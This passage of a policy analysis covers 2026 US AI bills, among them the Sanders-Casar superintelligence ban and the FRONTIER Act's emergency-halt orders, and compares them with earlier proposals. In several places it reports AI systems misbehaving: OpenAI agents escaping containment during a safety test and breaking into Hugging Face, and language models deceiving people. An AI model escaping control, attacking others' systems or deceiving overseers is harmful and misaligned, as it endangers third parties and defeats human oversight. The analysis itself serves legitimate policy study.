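People who want to wait for proof of safety may still want superintelligence eventually, unlike those who say "never". FLI's announcement blurred this distinction further. A version dated March 2026, Hardin's *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, claims in its headline that the poll "Shows Americans Don't Want It". It would have been more accurate to say that most Americans don't want it yet, or don't want it without proof that it is safe.

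The condition probably raised the figure too, because few people will tell a pollster that a company should build something before anyone knows whether it is safe. Support would probably have been lower than 64 percent if the question had been whether Congress should permanently ban superintelligence and imprison offenders for up to 20 years, even if China continued developing it. Asking about "AI capable of overthrowing the government" could have raised support. FLI paid for the survey while promoting the policy. The result may still be accurate, but this is a reason to want a neutral organisation to ask the same question.

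A national total also cannot show whether Republicans and Democrats answered alike. The polls of 2026 help little, because they mostly measured other worries. One by the Associated Press, the research centre NORC and an energy institute at the University of Chicago found that 53 percent of Americans were extremely or very concerned about AI's environmental impact, up from 41 percent a year earlier. Democrats accounted for much of the increase, according to an Associated Press report in the Los Angeles Times, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). But voters can worry about a data centre's water supply without having any view on superintelligence, so the parties may not be divided in the same way over a ban.

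### The ban becomes a bill

Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent who sits with the Democrats, first tried to slow AI by restricting data centers, proposing the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) in March 2026. The bill's summary, *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act Section by Section* (2026), begins its case with job losses, quoting Elon Musk's remark that "AI and robots will replace all jobs" and Dario Amodei's prediction that AI could displace half of entry-level white-collar jobs within five years.

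On 3 September Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, this time putting more weight on the risk of losing control of AI. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that their announcement cited the attack on the software company Hugging Face by more than a thousand OpenAI agents that had escaped containment during a safety exercise. They filed the bill three weeks later, as S. 5493 in the Senate and H.R. 10538 in the House.

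Between those dates they narrowed their description of superintelligence. The first summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, described it as AI that could "match or exceed" human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. A lawyer could have argued that chatbots already on sale met that test. The later release, which the Orlando Advocate reprinted as *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, describes it as AI that exceeds human performance across most domains. Both versions also cover AI able to disempower humanity, for instance by overthrowing the government.

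A second ban restores much of the lost breadth by covering systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics". According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), these include the capacity to improve the design of nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, or to modify the system's own functions. Researchers have already found language models deceiving people, so a strict regulator could apply this ban to current products.

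The bill would also pause work on advanced AI, which it generally defines as any system trained with at least 10^25 operations, about half the outside estimate for GPT-4. According to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune a covered system, or deploy an unreleased one, until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had issued safety rules. On that description, a company could not retrain a released model to correct a safety fault. Because the department must be fully staffed, a Senate that refused to confirm its leaders could also prolong the pause indefinitely.

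After the pause, companies would have to submit plans before developing an advanced system and get the department's approval before releasing it. Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* adds that the department could order companies to disconnect a dangerous system from the internet or make it inoperable. Company decision-makers who recklessly broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, and the sponsors compare the prison terms to those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Other individuals could face a ten-year ban from the industry. Under what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", a company could lose its authorisation to operate and forfeit assets.

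Sanders and Casar's bill combines a permanent ban with licensing, and its regulator would resemble RAAIA's.

### What politicians did with it

Wu (2026) reported in *Progressive Democrats push superintelligence ban* that progressives in Congress saw the bill as a top priority for both lawmakers and possible Democratic presidential candidates. Yassamin Ansari, an Arizona Democrat, joined Casar in introducing the House version. Casar's argument was as much about trust in companies as about extinction. He said that letting firms make voluntary commitments based on their own tolerance for risk "is not how this works in any other industry".

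Other Democrats proposed measures short of a ban. On the day of the Senate filing, Representative Ro Khanna of California called for an agreement with China on "basic inspections and safety standards". The governors of Maryland and California also took up AI regulation that month, one with a plan and the other with an executive order on independent oversight of AI companies.

Neither Roll Call nor the Associated Press named a Republican member of Congress who supported the bill. Sanders did have an ally outside Congress in Bannon. Both had publicly opposed data centres, and they appeared with other Republicans at a conference on AI that month. Among Republican senators, Josh Hawley had proposed a more limited measure. His 2025 bill with Richard Blumenthal defines artificial superintelligence, as Congress Docket notes, but relies on federal testing of advanced systems, not on a permanent ban.

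Trump opposed prohibiting superintelligence. At the United Nations the day before the Senate filing, he attacked a "globalist scheme to control" AI and said that whoever wins superintelligence wins. Sanders replied by citing a Republican precedent, Ronald Reagan's nuclear treaty with the Soviet Union. Both men made national security arguments, Trump about the danger of China developing superintelligence first and Sanders about the danger of anyone developing it.

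Brendan Steinhauser, a former Republican campaign strategist who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, took a position between them. He shared the sponsors' fear but declined to endorse their bill. Earlier that month he had called for an "enforceable, verifiable" deal between Trump and Xi Jinping. He said that Sanders and Casar deserved credit for taking superintelligence seriously, but that "a more measured approach is necessary".

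Daniel Castro of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a technology think tank, called the plan "a profound mistake". He said more capable AI could speed up medical research and lower costs for families (ITIF, 2026). But some AI company employees endorsed the bill. Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind engineer speaking for himself, said the most likely outcome of the current path was "an existential catastrophe for humanity".

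The day after Democrats won both chambers in November, Ansari demanded that the party put a pause and a superintelligence ban at the top of its agenda "on day 1". Tom's Hardware's *Congresswoman calls for artificial superintelligence ban after Democrats' seismic midterm sweep* reports one reply from a user with terminal lung cancer, who asked her to reconsider because AI research might save his life.

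Her sponsors will have to start again, because unpassed bills expire when the new Congress meets in January 2027. Democratic leaders have not taken up her demand. Hakeem Jeffries, the incoming Speaker, had not decided in the autumn whether to create even a select panel on AI, and some incoming committee chairs were lobbying against one to protect their jurisdiction, according to Lau and colleagues. If Trump vetoed a ban, supporters would need two-thirds of each chamber to override him. With 259 Democrats in the House and 56 in the Senate, they would need at least 31 Republican representatives and 11 Republican senators, assuming every member votes and no Democrat defects.

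### Why a ban drew both sides

The call for a ban attracted Bannon and Beck, while RAAIA could not find one sponsor, even though a ban is more drastic than a licence. This is partly because signing a statement is easier than sponsoring a bill. Bannon never had to defend a definition or vote for a budget. Conservatives might also have signed a one-sentence statement calling for dangerous AI to be made safe before release.

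The Statement also gave critics no clauses to attack. Events in September 2026 fit this explanation well. The ban by then had clauses, and Stoll's *Bernie Sanders Proposes AI Superintelligence Ban With ‘Corporate Death Penalty’*, an article for the conservative Daily Wire, took its headline from one of them. But the bill differed from the Statement in other ways too. Its lead sponsor was a democratic socialist, it came six weeks before an election, and a Republican president opposed it. Republicans might have avoided even a one-sentence bill under those conditions.

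A better comparison is the short 2023 framework from Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, which put licensing first. Brevity helped there as well, so it can explain support for a vague proposal whether it calls for a ban or a licence. Support for a short proposal to ban superintelligence therefore does not show that people prefer a ban to a licence.

Another possibility is that conservatives dislike regulators more than rules. A ban applies to everyone, whereas a licensing agency decides which companies may proceed and can grow. The Trump administration's positions give this some support. According to Forkast, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and White House science adviser Michael Kratsios co-hosted the framing of G20 principles in September 2026 that advise against new regulators for AI. An executive order by Trump also ruled out mandatory licensing before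 release. However, Trump also opposes slowing AI development, so removing the agency would not have won him over.

The theory is even weaker as an account of how a ban would work. Somebody has to decide whether a system counts as superintelligent, and under the Statement somebody also has to decide when scientists agree. Congress could leave the first question to prosecutors and juries, but they would normally decide it after the system existed, which is too late if the fear behind the ban is correct. A signer may well have imagined a ban without bureaucrats, but Aguirre, ControlAI, and Sanders and Casar all added licensing or government approval when they worked out the details.

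The Statement had another advantage over licensing because it prohibited something nobody had yet built. A permit system affects this year's products and the people who earn money from them. In 2025, a conservative broadcaster or a Democrat who used a chatbot every day could oppose superintelligence without asking any company to withdraw a model. Sanders and Casar gave up that advantage when they set the threshold for their pause at 10^25 operations, a level that OpenAI had probably passed with GPT-4.

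## Why did emergency powers and criminal penalties return in federal bills?

On 23 July, two months before Sanders and Casar filed their ban, the California Republican Jay Obernolte introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) in the U.S. House of Representatives, with the Massachusetts Democrat Lori Trahan as his main co-author. Like the ban, the bill would let an official halt AI work and would send people who defied the order to prison. RAAIA had combined the same two powers in 2024, but the frontier laws that California and New York had since enacted contained neither, and Obernolte and Trahan's own draft of early June 2026 had no emergency power. They most likely added one because the Trump administration used export controls later that June to take two Anthropic models off the market. The prison term goes back further, to a Senate bill of December 2024.

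### The Senate bills of 2024 and 2025

The four U.S. senators who had published a framework on extreme AI risks in April 2024 followed it with a bill in December. Mitt Romney, a Republican, filed it as the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (S. 5616). It covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations that were either general-purpose or designed for sensitive fields such as biology and cyber security.

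A developer that wanted to release such a model would first have to run an evaluation designed by a new office in the Commerce Department and send in the results. The head of the office could then review the model for up to 90 days. If the model posed "insufficiently mitigated" chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber risks to national security, the office could forbid its release. The developer could ask for a second review or appeal to the Secretary of Commerce, and either could take another 90 days. Anyone who knowingly released a forbidden model would face up to ten years in prison. Other violations would carry fines of up to $1 million a day.

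This was a power of veto, slightly weaker than a licence. Under RAAIA, a developer with no answer from the agency had no permit, whereas S. 5616 forbade only the release of models that the office had prohibited. It did not expressly make a developer wait for a decision, though the Secretary could have set a timetable by regulation. The office would have set standards for how developers test models for dangers during training, but it could not have stopped a training run or a company's internal use of its own model, and it had no emergency powers. RAAIA's registry had covered single chips, but under S. 5616 only the owners of very large data centres, capable of 10^20 operations a second, would have had to report the centres' locations.

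The bill expired about two weeks later, when that Congress ended. But two Republicans, Romney and Jerry Moran, had backed a ten-year prison term for releasing an AI model against orders, so the events of 2026 cannot fully explain the criminal penalties in federal bills.

In September 2025, Senators Hawley and Blumenthal filed the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which used the same threshold and moved the work to the Department of Energy. According to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, the department would have 90 days to set up a testing programme that every developer above the threshold would have to join. Developers would hand over code, training data and model weights on request. The tests would cover dangers including loss of control, use by foreign adversaries, threats to critical infrastructure and "scheming behavior".

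Hawley and Blumenthal's bill barred developers from releasing a model without complying, and the penalty was the fine of $1 million a day that Nextgov had reported. The Energy Secretary could propose a new definition of an advanced system, but it would take effect only if Congress approved it by joint resolution. RAAIA, by contrast, was written to let its agency tighten rules even after Congress had cancelled them.

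### The draft of June 2026

The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, the discussion draft that Obernolte and Trahan released on 4 June, gave nobody the power to block a model. Frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk, and an independent verification organisation would check twice a year whether the plan was adequate and the company was following it. Violations of these rules would carry civil penalties of up to $1 million a day, and the Attorney General could ask a court to make a company comply.

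An auditor who found an imminent catastrophic risk had seven days to refer it to the Attorney General, but only if the risk came from the developer's failure to comply with the audit rules. If a company followed every rule and its model was still dangerous, there was no violation to refer. The drafters evidently suspected the government might need more power, because they told a federal AI centre to report to Congress by 2028 on gaps in its legal authority.

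*Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) lists two technology trade associations among the draft's supporters. Consumer groups and the AFL-CIO, the main federation of American unions, criticised the draft's three-year override of state laws on AI development. Representative Ted Lieu of California and his fellow chairs of a House Democratic commission on AI said the draft could not "serve as the basis for productive dialogue".

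As a single bill, the draft would have gone to as many as eight committees, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). Obernolte and Trahan split it up, and the part on catastrophic risk became the FRONTIER Act. They filed the act seven weeks after releasing the draft, with a new 17-page section on emergency orders.

### How an emergency order would work

Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a developer's training, release or internal use of a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". There must be a foreseeable and material risk that the model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The harm must come from the model giving help with a weapon that is not publicly available, committing a cyberattack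 or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading human control.

Those conditions are demanding, but the bill defines "imminent" loosely, as "present or impending", without specifying whether that means hours or months.

The Secretary would have to begin with a provisional order, which would need only a preliminary determination and take effect as soon as the company received it. Before issuing the order, the Secretary would normally give the company notice and a chance to fix the problem. The Secretary could skip this step if the danger was too close to wait, but would have to explain why in writing and give the company that chance promptly afterwards.

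A provisional order lasts at most 45 days. The company has ten days to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary then has 30 days to hold it and decide. At the hearing, the Secretary must hand over the information behind the order and show that adequate evidence supports it. However, the Secretary is both a party to the dispute and its judge.

A final order requires a written finding with facts and reasons. If the department has published methods for assessing such risks, it must apply them and attach the results. The order lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it for up to 90 days at a time, but each renewal requires a new finding. The order must state the conditions for ending it, and the Secretary must lift it once those conditions are met or the risk has passed. Congress gets a copy of every order within three days.

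Suppose a company receives a provisional order on 1 March and waits until the last possible day, 11 March, to ask for a hearing. The Secretary must decide by 10 April and the provisional order runs out on 15 April, which leaves five days to issue a final order or let the company go back to work. A final order issued on 14 April would last until 13 July. If the company had asked for its hearing on 2 March, the decision would have been due by 1 April and the provisional order would have lapsed a week later at the latest, so a company gains by asking early.

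While only a provisional order was in force, no court could review it except on a claim that the law itself was unconstitutional. The company in the example might therefore go six weeks without a judge looking at the evidence. After a final order, it could sue in the federal district court in Washington, which would have to set a schedule within ten days. The order would stay in force during the case unless the judge suspended it. The judge could cancel it if it was arbitrary or unlawful, the usual test for an agency's decision. RAAIA included a special test that made it harder for courts to overturn stricter rules.

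An order would also bind the developer's affiliates and anyone who knowingly joined them in the forbidden work. Unless the Secretary decided otherwise, it would cover modified versions of the model and later models trained largely on its outputs. It would probably not bind someone who had already downloaded open weights and was running them independently, so it could not recall a published model.

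The civil penalty is up to $10 million per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation. A company with revenue of $5 billion over three years takes in about $4.6 million a day, so the daily fine could be more than twice its daily revenue. Anyone who wilfully violates an order, or wilfully directs or induces someone else to do so, faces a criminal penalty of up to ten years in prison, a fine of up to $1 million per violation, or both. In federal criminal law, "wilfully" normally means knowing that the conduct was unlawful, so an engineer who had never heard of the order would have a defence. The penalties for breaking the bill's reporting and audit rules are civil, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*.

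### Licences for auditors

The FRONTIER Act would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who would license independent verification organisations after finding that they were independent of the industry and had an adequate plan for assessing models. Developers would not need a licence to train or release a model.

Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would have to hire an auditor. The auditor could recommend changes but could not stop a release. If the auditor concluded that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the case to the Secretary for a possible emergency order. The referral no longer depended on whether the company had broken a rule, which closed the gap in Obernolte and Trahan's June draft.

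An auditor would lose its licence if a model it had verified turned out not to be safe enough, unless it had warned the developer and recommended the right fixes. Auditors would therefore have good reason to be strict. Oddly, though, the bill calls a risk acceptable when a model's expected benefits outweigh it, so a very useful model could pass with a higher chance of catastrophe than a less useful one.

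The Secretary could come close to licensing a particular model by issuing an order that, for example, forbade its use unless the developer had specified safeguards in place. But the government would first have to show a danger, whereas RAAIA required the developer of a high-concern model to show that it was safe.

### RAAIA's emergency powers compared

The table sets section 8 beside the emergency clauses of RAAIA, as Mowshowitz, Green-Lowe and Reason described them.

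| | RAAIA (2024) | FRONTIER Act (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Who could act | The President; the agency's Administrator could act first | The Secretary of Commerce |
| Grounds | A risk to national security related to AI | An imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a frontier model |
| What they could halt | Anything up to all frontier AI work | Specified models of the developer named in the order |
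| Other powers | Seizing model weights, limiting access to hardware, and other actions the Administrator thought necessary | Requiring particular safeguards or limiting particular uses |
| First time limit | Two months (Green-Lowe) or six (Reason) without the President's approval | 45 days |
| Longest duration | One year, then only with Congress's approval | No maximum; a new finding every 90 days |
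| Penalty for defiance | 10 to 25 years in prison | Up to 10 years in prison, a fine of up to $1 million, or both; civil penalties of up to $10 million a day |

Section 8 is narrower in most respects. A Secretary who wanted to shut down the whole frontier industry would have to issue and justify a separate order for each company. The section does not allow anyone to seize or destroy chips.

Section 8 is looser than RAAIA on how long a halt can last. A Secretary of Commerce could keep renewing an order for five years without a vote in Congress, if each renewal rested on current facts and survived any lawsuit. Section 8 also offers no compensation, which the Gladstone plan and RAIA did.

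Critics complained that RAAIA's rules were easy to tighten and hard to loosen, whereas under FRONTIER the Under Secretary may raise the thresholds for computing, revenue and spending but not lower them. If better algorithms made dangerous models possible with 10^25 operations, Congress would have to pass another law to cover them.

Neil Chilson's 2024 complaint that one appointed official could close the industry "on his own authority" therefore applies only in part to section 8. One official can still act alone, and for longer than six months, but only against one developer at a time, and court review is available after the first few weeks. Chilson's objections about Congress and the courts mostly do not apply to FRONTIER, because its rules would go through the usual public comment and it has nothing like RAAIA's 20 percent rule.

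Will Duffield's objection about prior restraint fits section 8 better. In *Freedman v. Maryland*, the Supreme Court required the censor to go to court, whereas section 8 leaves the company to sue, and only after a final order. This would be a weakness if judges treated releasing a model as speech.

### The models that went off the market

In early June 2026 Trump signed an executive order asking developers to voluntarily submit advanced models for review up to 30 days before giving them to "trusted partners". The administration soon went well beyond voluntary review. Lau and colleagues report that it imposed export controls that forced Anthropic to withdraw public access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. Members of Congress from both parties demanded to know the legal basis for the controls on Anthropic, and Legion LegalTech, a legal technology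 firm, sued. By the end of the month the Commerce Department had rescinded the controls, but it reserved the right to reconsider.

When RAAIA proposed giving officials emergency powers in 2024, nobody had yet used such powers on an AI model. By July 2026 the administration had used export-control powers to take two leading models off the market. The main export statute, the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, exempts most decisions made under it from ordinary judicial review and punishes wilful violations with up to 20 years in prison, twice the maximum in section 8.

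The strongest sign that June's events shaped the bill is a clause near the end of section 8. It makes the section the only way for any federal official, "including the President", to limit a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. Any other attempt would be unenforceable, and the company could sue to stop it. A drafter who only wanted to give the government a new power would have had little reason to take away its old ones. The clause makes much more sense as a response to the Commerce Department withdrawing two models and then putting them back.

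This explanation is an inference from the timing and the wording. Trahan's summary describes the clause but doesn't explain why it is there. In a statement quoted in Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), Obernolte promised protection from catastrophic risk and "clear rules of the road" for developers. The second phrase is consistent with the explanation but is only weak evidence for it.

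The clause might not have stopped the June controls either. It covers only actions that officials take, at least in substantial part, because of an imminent catastrophic risk. An administration could argue that it was restricting a model to keep it from a foreign rival, and a court would have to decide whether that was the real reason.

### The attack on Hugging Face

The attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, the other obvious candidate, is unlikely to be the origin of section 8 because the dates are too close together. The agents broke in between 11 and 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. According to OpenAI's August 2026 report, the company worked out on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible. The sponsors' text of the bill is dated 22 July and already contains all of section 8. The sponsors are unlikely to have written its 17 pages of hearing deadlines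 and appeal rules in two days. The attack may still have made them more determined or won them support afterwards.

The incident had a clearer effect on what came next. In August, Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat who had supported the June draft, wanted to add language on containing AI systems to the FRONTIER Act because of the incident (Kelley 2026, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*). He presumably thought the bill as filed did not deal with it well enough.

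WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reports that Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, cited the attack when they announced a Stop Rogue AI Act in September. Their bill would have a federal standards institute develop ways to discover and control AI agents. WLRN also describes the AI Kill Switch Act, which Ted Lieu and the Texas Republican Nathaniel Moran filed on the same day as FRONTIER. It would require developers of advanced systems to maintain a way of shutting them down. That would complement section 8, since an order to stop is of little use if the developer cannot switch the system off.

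The attack also shows a difference between the federal bills. OpenAI's agents were being tested and had not been released. S. 5616 set testing and security standards for developers, but it let officials forbid only a model's release, so they could not have used that power to halt the test. Section 8 covers development and internal use, but to halt such a test, the Secretary would have had to find that it risked more than $1 billion in damage or dozens of casualties in one incident. A large group of agents breaking into other companies' computers might have met that standard, but OpenAI could have disputed it. The actual damage was apparently far smaller. In November, the law firm Baker Botts reviewed the incidents that leading laboratories had disclosed and found none with losses above $1 billion or widespread deaths (*Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill*, 2026).

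### What the companies proposed

By the summer, some of the companies that would be subject to such orders accepted that the government should be able to stop a dangerous model. Dario Amodei proposed in June that governments be able to block high-risk deployments after mandatory outside testing. His company, Anthropic, then drafted a bill and shared it privately with members of Congress. The draft was based on a framework that Anthropic had published in June. The framework applied only to developers of very large models, and only if the developer earned more than $500 million a year from AI or spent more than $1 billion a year on AI research.

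Baker Botts describes a text much like FRONTIER. Outside evaluators would notify the Commerce Department of an imminent risk within 72 hours. The threshold is again more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. All other federal agencies would lose the power to suspend a model.

One large difference between the two proposals is when a judge gets involved. The FRONTIER Act would let an official act before a judge reviews the decision. Under Anthropic's draft, the Commerce Department could not issue an order itself and would have to ask a federal judge in Washington to halt the model. This protects a company from a mistaken or politically motivated official, and it comes closer to what the Supreme Court required in *Freedman*. But it also takes time, and if a model was escaping from its developer's control, the hours needed to persuade a judge could matter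 a great deal.

Anthropic had good reason of its own to want such a law, because it had lost two products to the export controls. Its position had also changed. In July 2024 it had asked California to greatly narrow any enforcement that came before harm occurred, but it now accepted a halt before harm if a judge approved it.

Anthropic's influence on section 8 is hard to establish. Baker Botts reported on Anthropic's draft bill in November, more than three months after FRONTIER, so Anthropic may have borrowed from Obernolte and Trahan. Anthropic's June framework came early enough to influence them, but the figures of 50 people and $1 billion were already in the discussion draft of 2 June. Hendrix cites DLA Piper lawyers who thought the discussion draft's frontier provisions drew on the laws of California, New York and Illinois. Baker Botts also traces some of Anthropic's language to California.

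Other support came too late to explain the bill. On 12 September Amodei published an essay calling for slower development of AI capabilities, and WLRN reports that Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk agreed with him. Lau and colleagues report that in November the Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, called for the government to have the authority to halt the deployment of models that pose catastrophic risks.

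### Did the advocates' drafts supply the wording?

FRONTIER and RAAIA both combine emergency halts with prison for people who ignore them. FRONTIER's sponsors may not have copied the Center for AI Policy's RAAIA, however, because closer models were available for particular clauses. FRONTIER's maximum prison term is ten years, as in S. 5616, whereas RAAIA sets ten years as the minimum for defying an order. Both FRONTIER and the Export Control Reform Act punish a wilful violation with a fine of up to $1 million, prison, or both.

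One of the bill's thresholds resembles one from the other side of the argument. The June draft defined large developers by a year's revenue, as California does. In July, Obernolte and Trahan added a test of at least $1 billion in AI development spending over 36 months. Dean Ball's 2025 model statute, which explicitly rejected licensing, applied to companies that had spent $1 billion on frontier AI research and development in three years. The Center for AI Policy's RAIA also used $1 billion, though its release gave no period. The figure could have come from Ball, RAIA or neither, and because $1 billion is an obvious round number, the resemblance is weak evidence of copying from either.

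Both the advocates and the sponsors of federal bills made drafting errors. Mowshowitz found a wrong cross-reference in RAAIA, which readers might have attributed to amateur drafting. But the sponsors' text of FRONTIER has a similar problem. It numbers its definitions from 1 to 22, while other sections refer to them by letter, as "subsection (l)" or "subsection (v)", evidently because someone changed the numbering without updating the references.

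### After the election

In September, according to Saxena, Obernolte was hoping for a November committee hearing on FRONTIER and said the parts of the original package could be recombined for a December floor vote. House Speaker Mike Johnson had just said that Congress could not rush AI legislation, and Trump had called the idea that AI would destroy the world a "hoax".

After the Democrats won both chambers, Trahan needed a Republican partner less. Lau and colleagues, citing Politico, report that she might advance her rewritten bill without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes by the end of November. Her version would leave stricter state laws in place and expand the reporting of safety incidents. It would also require companies to disclose any recursive self-improvement, meaning the use of AI to develop its own successors with little human involvement, and to submit that work to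 audits. The July text would have indefinitely overridden state rules on transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. That was one of its main attractions for companies that wanted a single national standard, so the rewritten bill may lose some industry support.

Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, released an outline of another proposal in November. Beyer also helped launch an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus with Moran, the Republican co-author of the Kill Switch Act, and the California Democrat George Whitesides. The caucus had more than two dozen members by 1 December and planned to investigate serious AI failures quickly and advise Congress on them.

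Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) expects the new Democratic majorities to press for rules on frontier models, and says both parties are interested enough for some bills to have a chance. But the law firm considers the scope and timing of any law uncertain while Trump is president. In its March 2026 framework, his administration asked Congress not to create a new federal rule-making body for AI, but FRONTIER would give rule-making power to a new under secretary. Trump would also have to sign a bill that, in Section 8, limits what the President could do to an AI company.

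## Is a modest AI law a first step toward licensing?

No legislature has yet required a licence to train a model. In September 2025 California made the largest AI developers publish safety plans. Within ten months Illinois had added yearly audits, and members of Congress had filed the FRONTIER Act, which would let an official halt a model. This order fits a foot-in-the-door argument, which an opponent of licensing could use to conclude that even the first, mild law was a mistake. But the events of 2026 explain the emergency powers better.

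### The argument in full

Critics of AI bills usually make only part of the argument. In full, it goes:

1. The people who back modest AI laws also want licensing.
2. Passing a modest law makes licensing more likely.
3. Licensing would be worse than having no AI law at all.
4. So anyone who accepts the first three points should oppose the modest law, even if they like what is in it.

Neil Chilson came close to making this argument in Reason in 2024. He called the language of California's SB 1047 "deceptively milder" than RAAIA's and thought this had helped the bill pass the state Senate. In 2026, David Sacks similarly accused Anthropic, which supported SB 53, of wanting a "permissioning regime". Both men mostly alleged hidden aims, which is the first premise. Chilson hardly needed the second, because he claimed that SB 1047's new office could itself block a research proposal it disliked.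 The bill's April 2024 text gave the office no such power.

Some advocates' statements help the critics. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, called SB 53 "a good first step for transparency" but "woefully inadequate" as a federal framework. It wanted a federal law to add outside checks on whether companies keep their promises, minimum standards for those promises, an agency that could update the rules, and legal authority to act in an emergency. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that promotes independent verification of AI, welcomed the FRONTIER Act as "the starting point" and asked for more government tools to make companies fix problems before a catastrophe is imminent.

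An opponent can fairly quote both groups as evidence that supporters of a modest law will later seek further regulation, but neither group called for licensing AI training in these statements. Americans for Responsible Innovation was also arguing against using SB 53 as the national standard, so it had a strong reason to emphasise the law's gaps. The first premise is well supported if "licensing" means further regulation, but much weaker if it means requiring government permission, which the Center for AI Policy openly wanted and many other supporters of these laws did not request.

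### How one law can lead to another

The second premise needs a mechanism. In *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope*, the law professor Eugene Volokh (2003) defines a slippery slope as any case where decision A materially raises the chance that other people will bring about decision B, whether or not a clear line separates the two. A duty to publish a safety plan is clearly different from a licence, but a later legislature may still choose to require a licence.

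His simplest mechanism is cost. Suppose a city votes on street cameras. Twenty percent of voters want none, 20 percent want cameras whose tapes the police soon erase, and 60 percent want face recognition and permanent archives as well. Thirty percent of each of the last two groups think any new system is too expensive. Full surveillance would get only 42 percent, while the mild version would pass with 56 percent. Once the cameras are up, the cost objection disappears and full surveillance gets 60 percent, so the people who voted for the mild version because they wanted nothing more have helped make full surveillance possible.

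An office that receives safety reports could work like the cameras. Congress might pay for a few people to read incident reports even if it would never pay for a licensing agency from scratch. Some years later, the office would have technical staff and a routine for getting documents from companies, and a short amendment could give it the power to block a release.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) contains many features of a licensing system. Large developers would have to file a disclosure statement and pay fees to support the register, and a company operating a frontier model without a current statement would owe $10,000 a day. Licensed auditors would see unredacted records, and a Commerce Department official could order an extra assessment at any time.

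Volokh's main example is gun registration, through which the government would know whose houses to search if it later banned guns. A register of frontier developers would be less useful, because so few companies can afford the training runs that officials already know who they are. But a licensing agency would lack people who can judge a model. Audits would help train such people, so they would probably do more than registration to make licensing easier.

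A law can also change what people believe. Many people assume that the reasons for an existing rule are probably sound, and Volokh argues that they may then accept other proposals that rest on the same reasons. Some campaigners count on this. Volokh's *Attitude-Altering Slippery Slopes* quotes the columnist Charles Krauthammer, who wanted a total gun ban and valued an assault weapons ban mainly as a way to "desensitize the public".

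After SB 53, a voter who had thought AI catastrophes were science fiction might notice that California law now defines them, and take the danger more seriously. Whether that makes her more willing to accept permits depends on why she thinks the law exists. If she thinks its purpose is to uphold the public's right to know what companies are doing, she has no new reason to want permits. Rizzo and Whitman also emphasise justification in *The Camel's Nose Is in the Tent*, because a public policy usually needs a stated reason. On this view, audits are riskier for opponents of licensing than disclosure is, because someone who agrees that a company should not assess its own safety may soon think that it should not decide alone when to release a model.

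A new law can also create groups with an interest in expanding it. The FRONTIER Act would create a trade of licensed auditors and protect them from almost all lawsuits over catastrophes caused by the models they assess. Auditing firms would have a reason to want more audits, and perhaps a rule that no company may release a model without an auditor's approval. According to Saxena, Representative Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat, said that both the large developers and the safety advocates already supported disclosure and third-party audits. But the two groups might well disagree about permits, because the developers would have to apply for them.

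Finally, people let small changes pass because fighting each one takes time and can make them look petty. A yearly audit could become a twice-yearly audit, then an audit before each major release, then a rule that the release must wait for the auditor's approval. That last rule is close to a licence, though nobody would have voted on licensing as such. This is probably the least likely route to AI licensing at present, because well-funded industry groups are watching for such bills.

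Volokh thought the only fairly plausible way for gun registration to lead to further laws was by reducing the practical and legal obstacles to them. An AI law could plausibly do the same, but only once an office or auditing system has run long enough to make the next law easier to carry out. SB 53 had been in force for less than seven months when the FRONTIER Act appeared.

### The experiment behind the phrase

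The phrase "foot in the door" comes from sales, but its scientific reputation rests on two experiments that psychologists Jonathan Freedman and Scott Fraser published in 1966. Macmillan Learning's *The safe-driving sign study* describes both.

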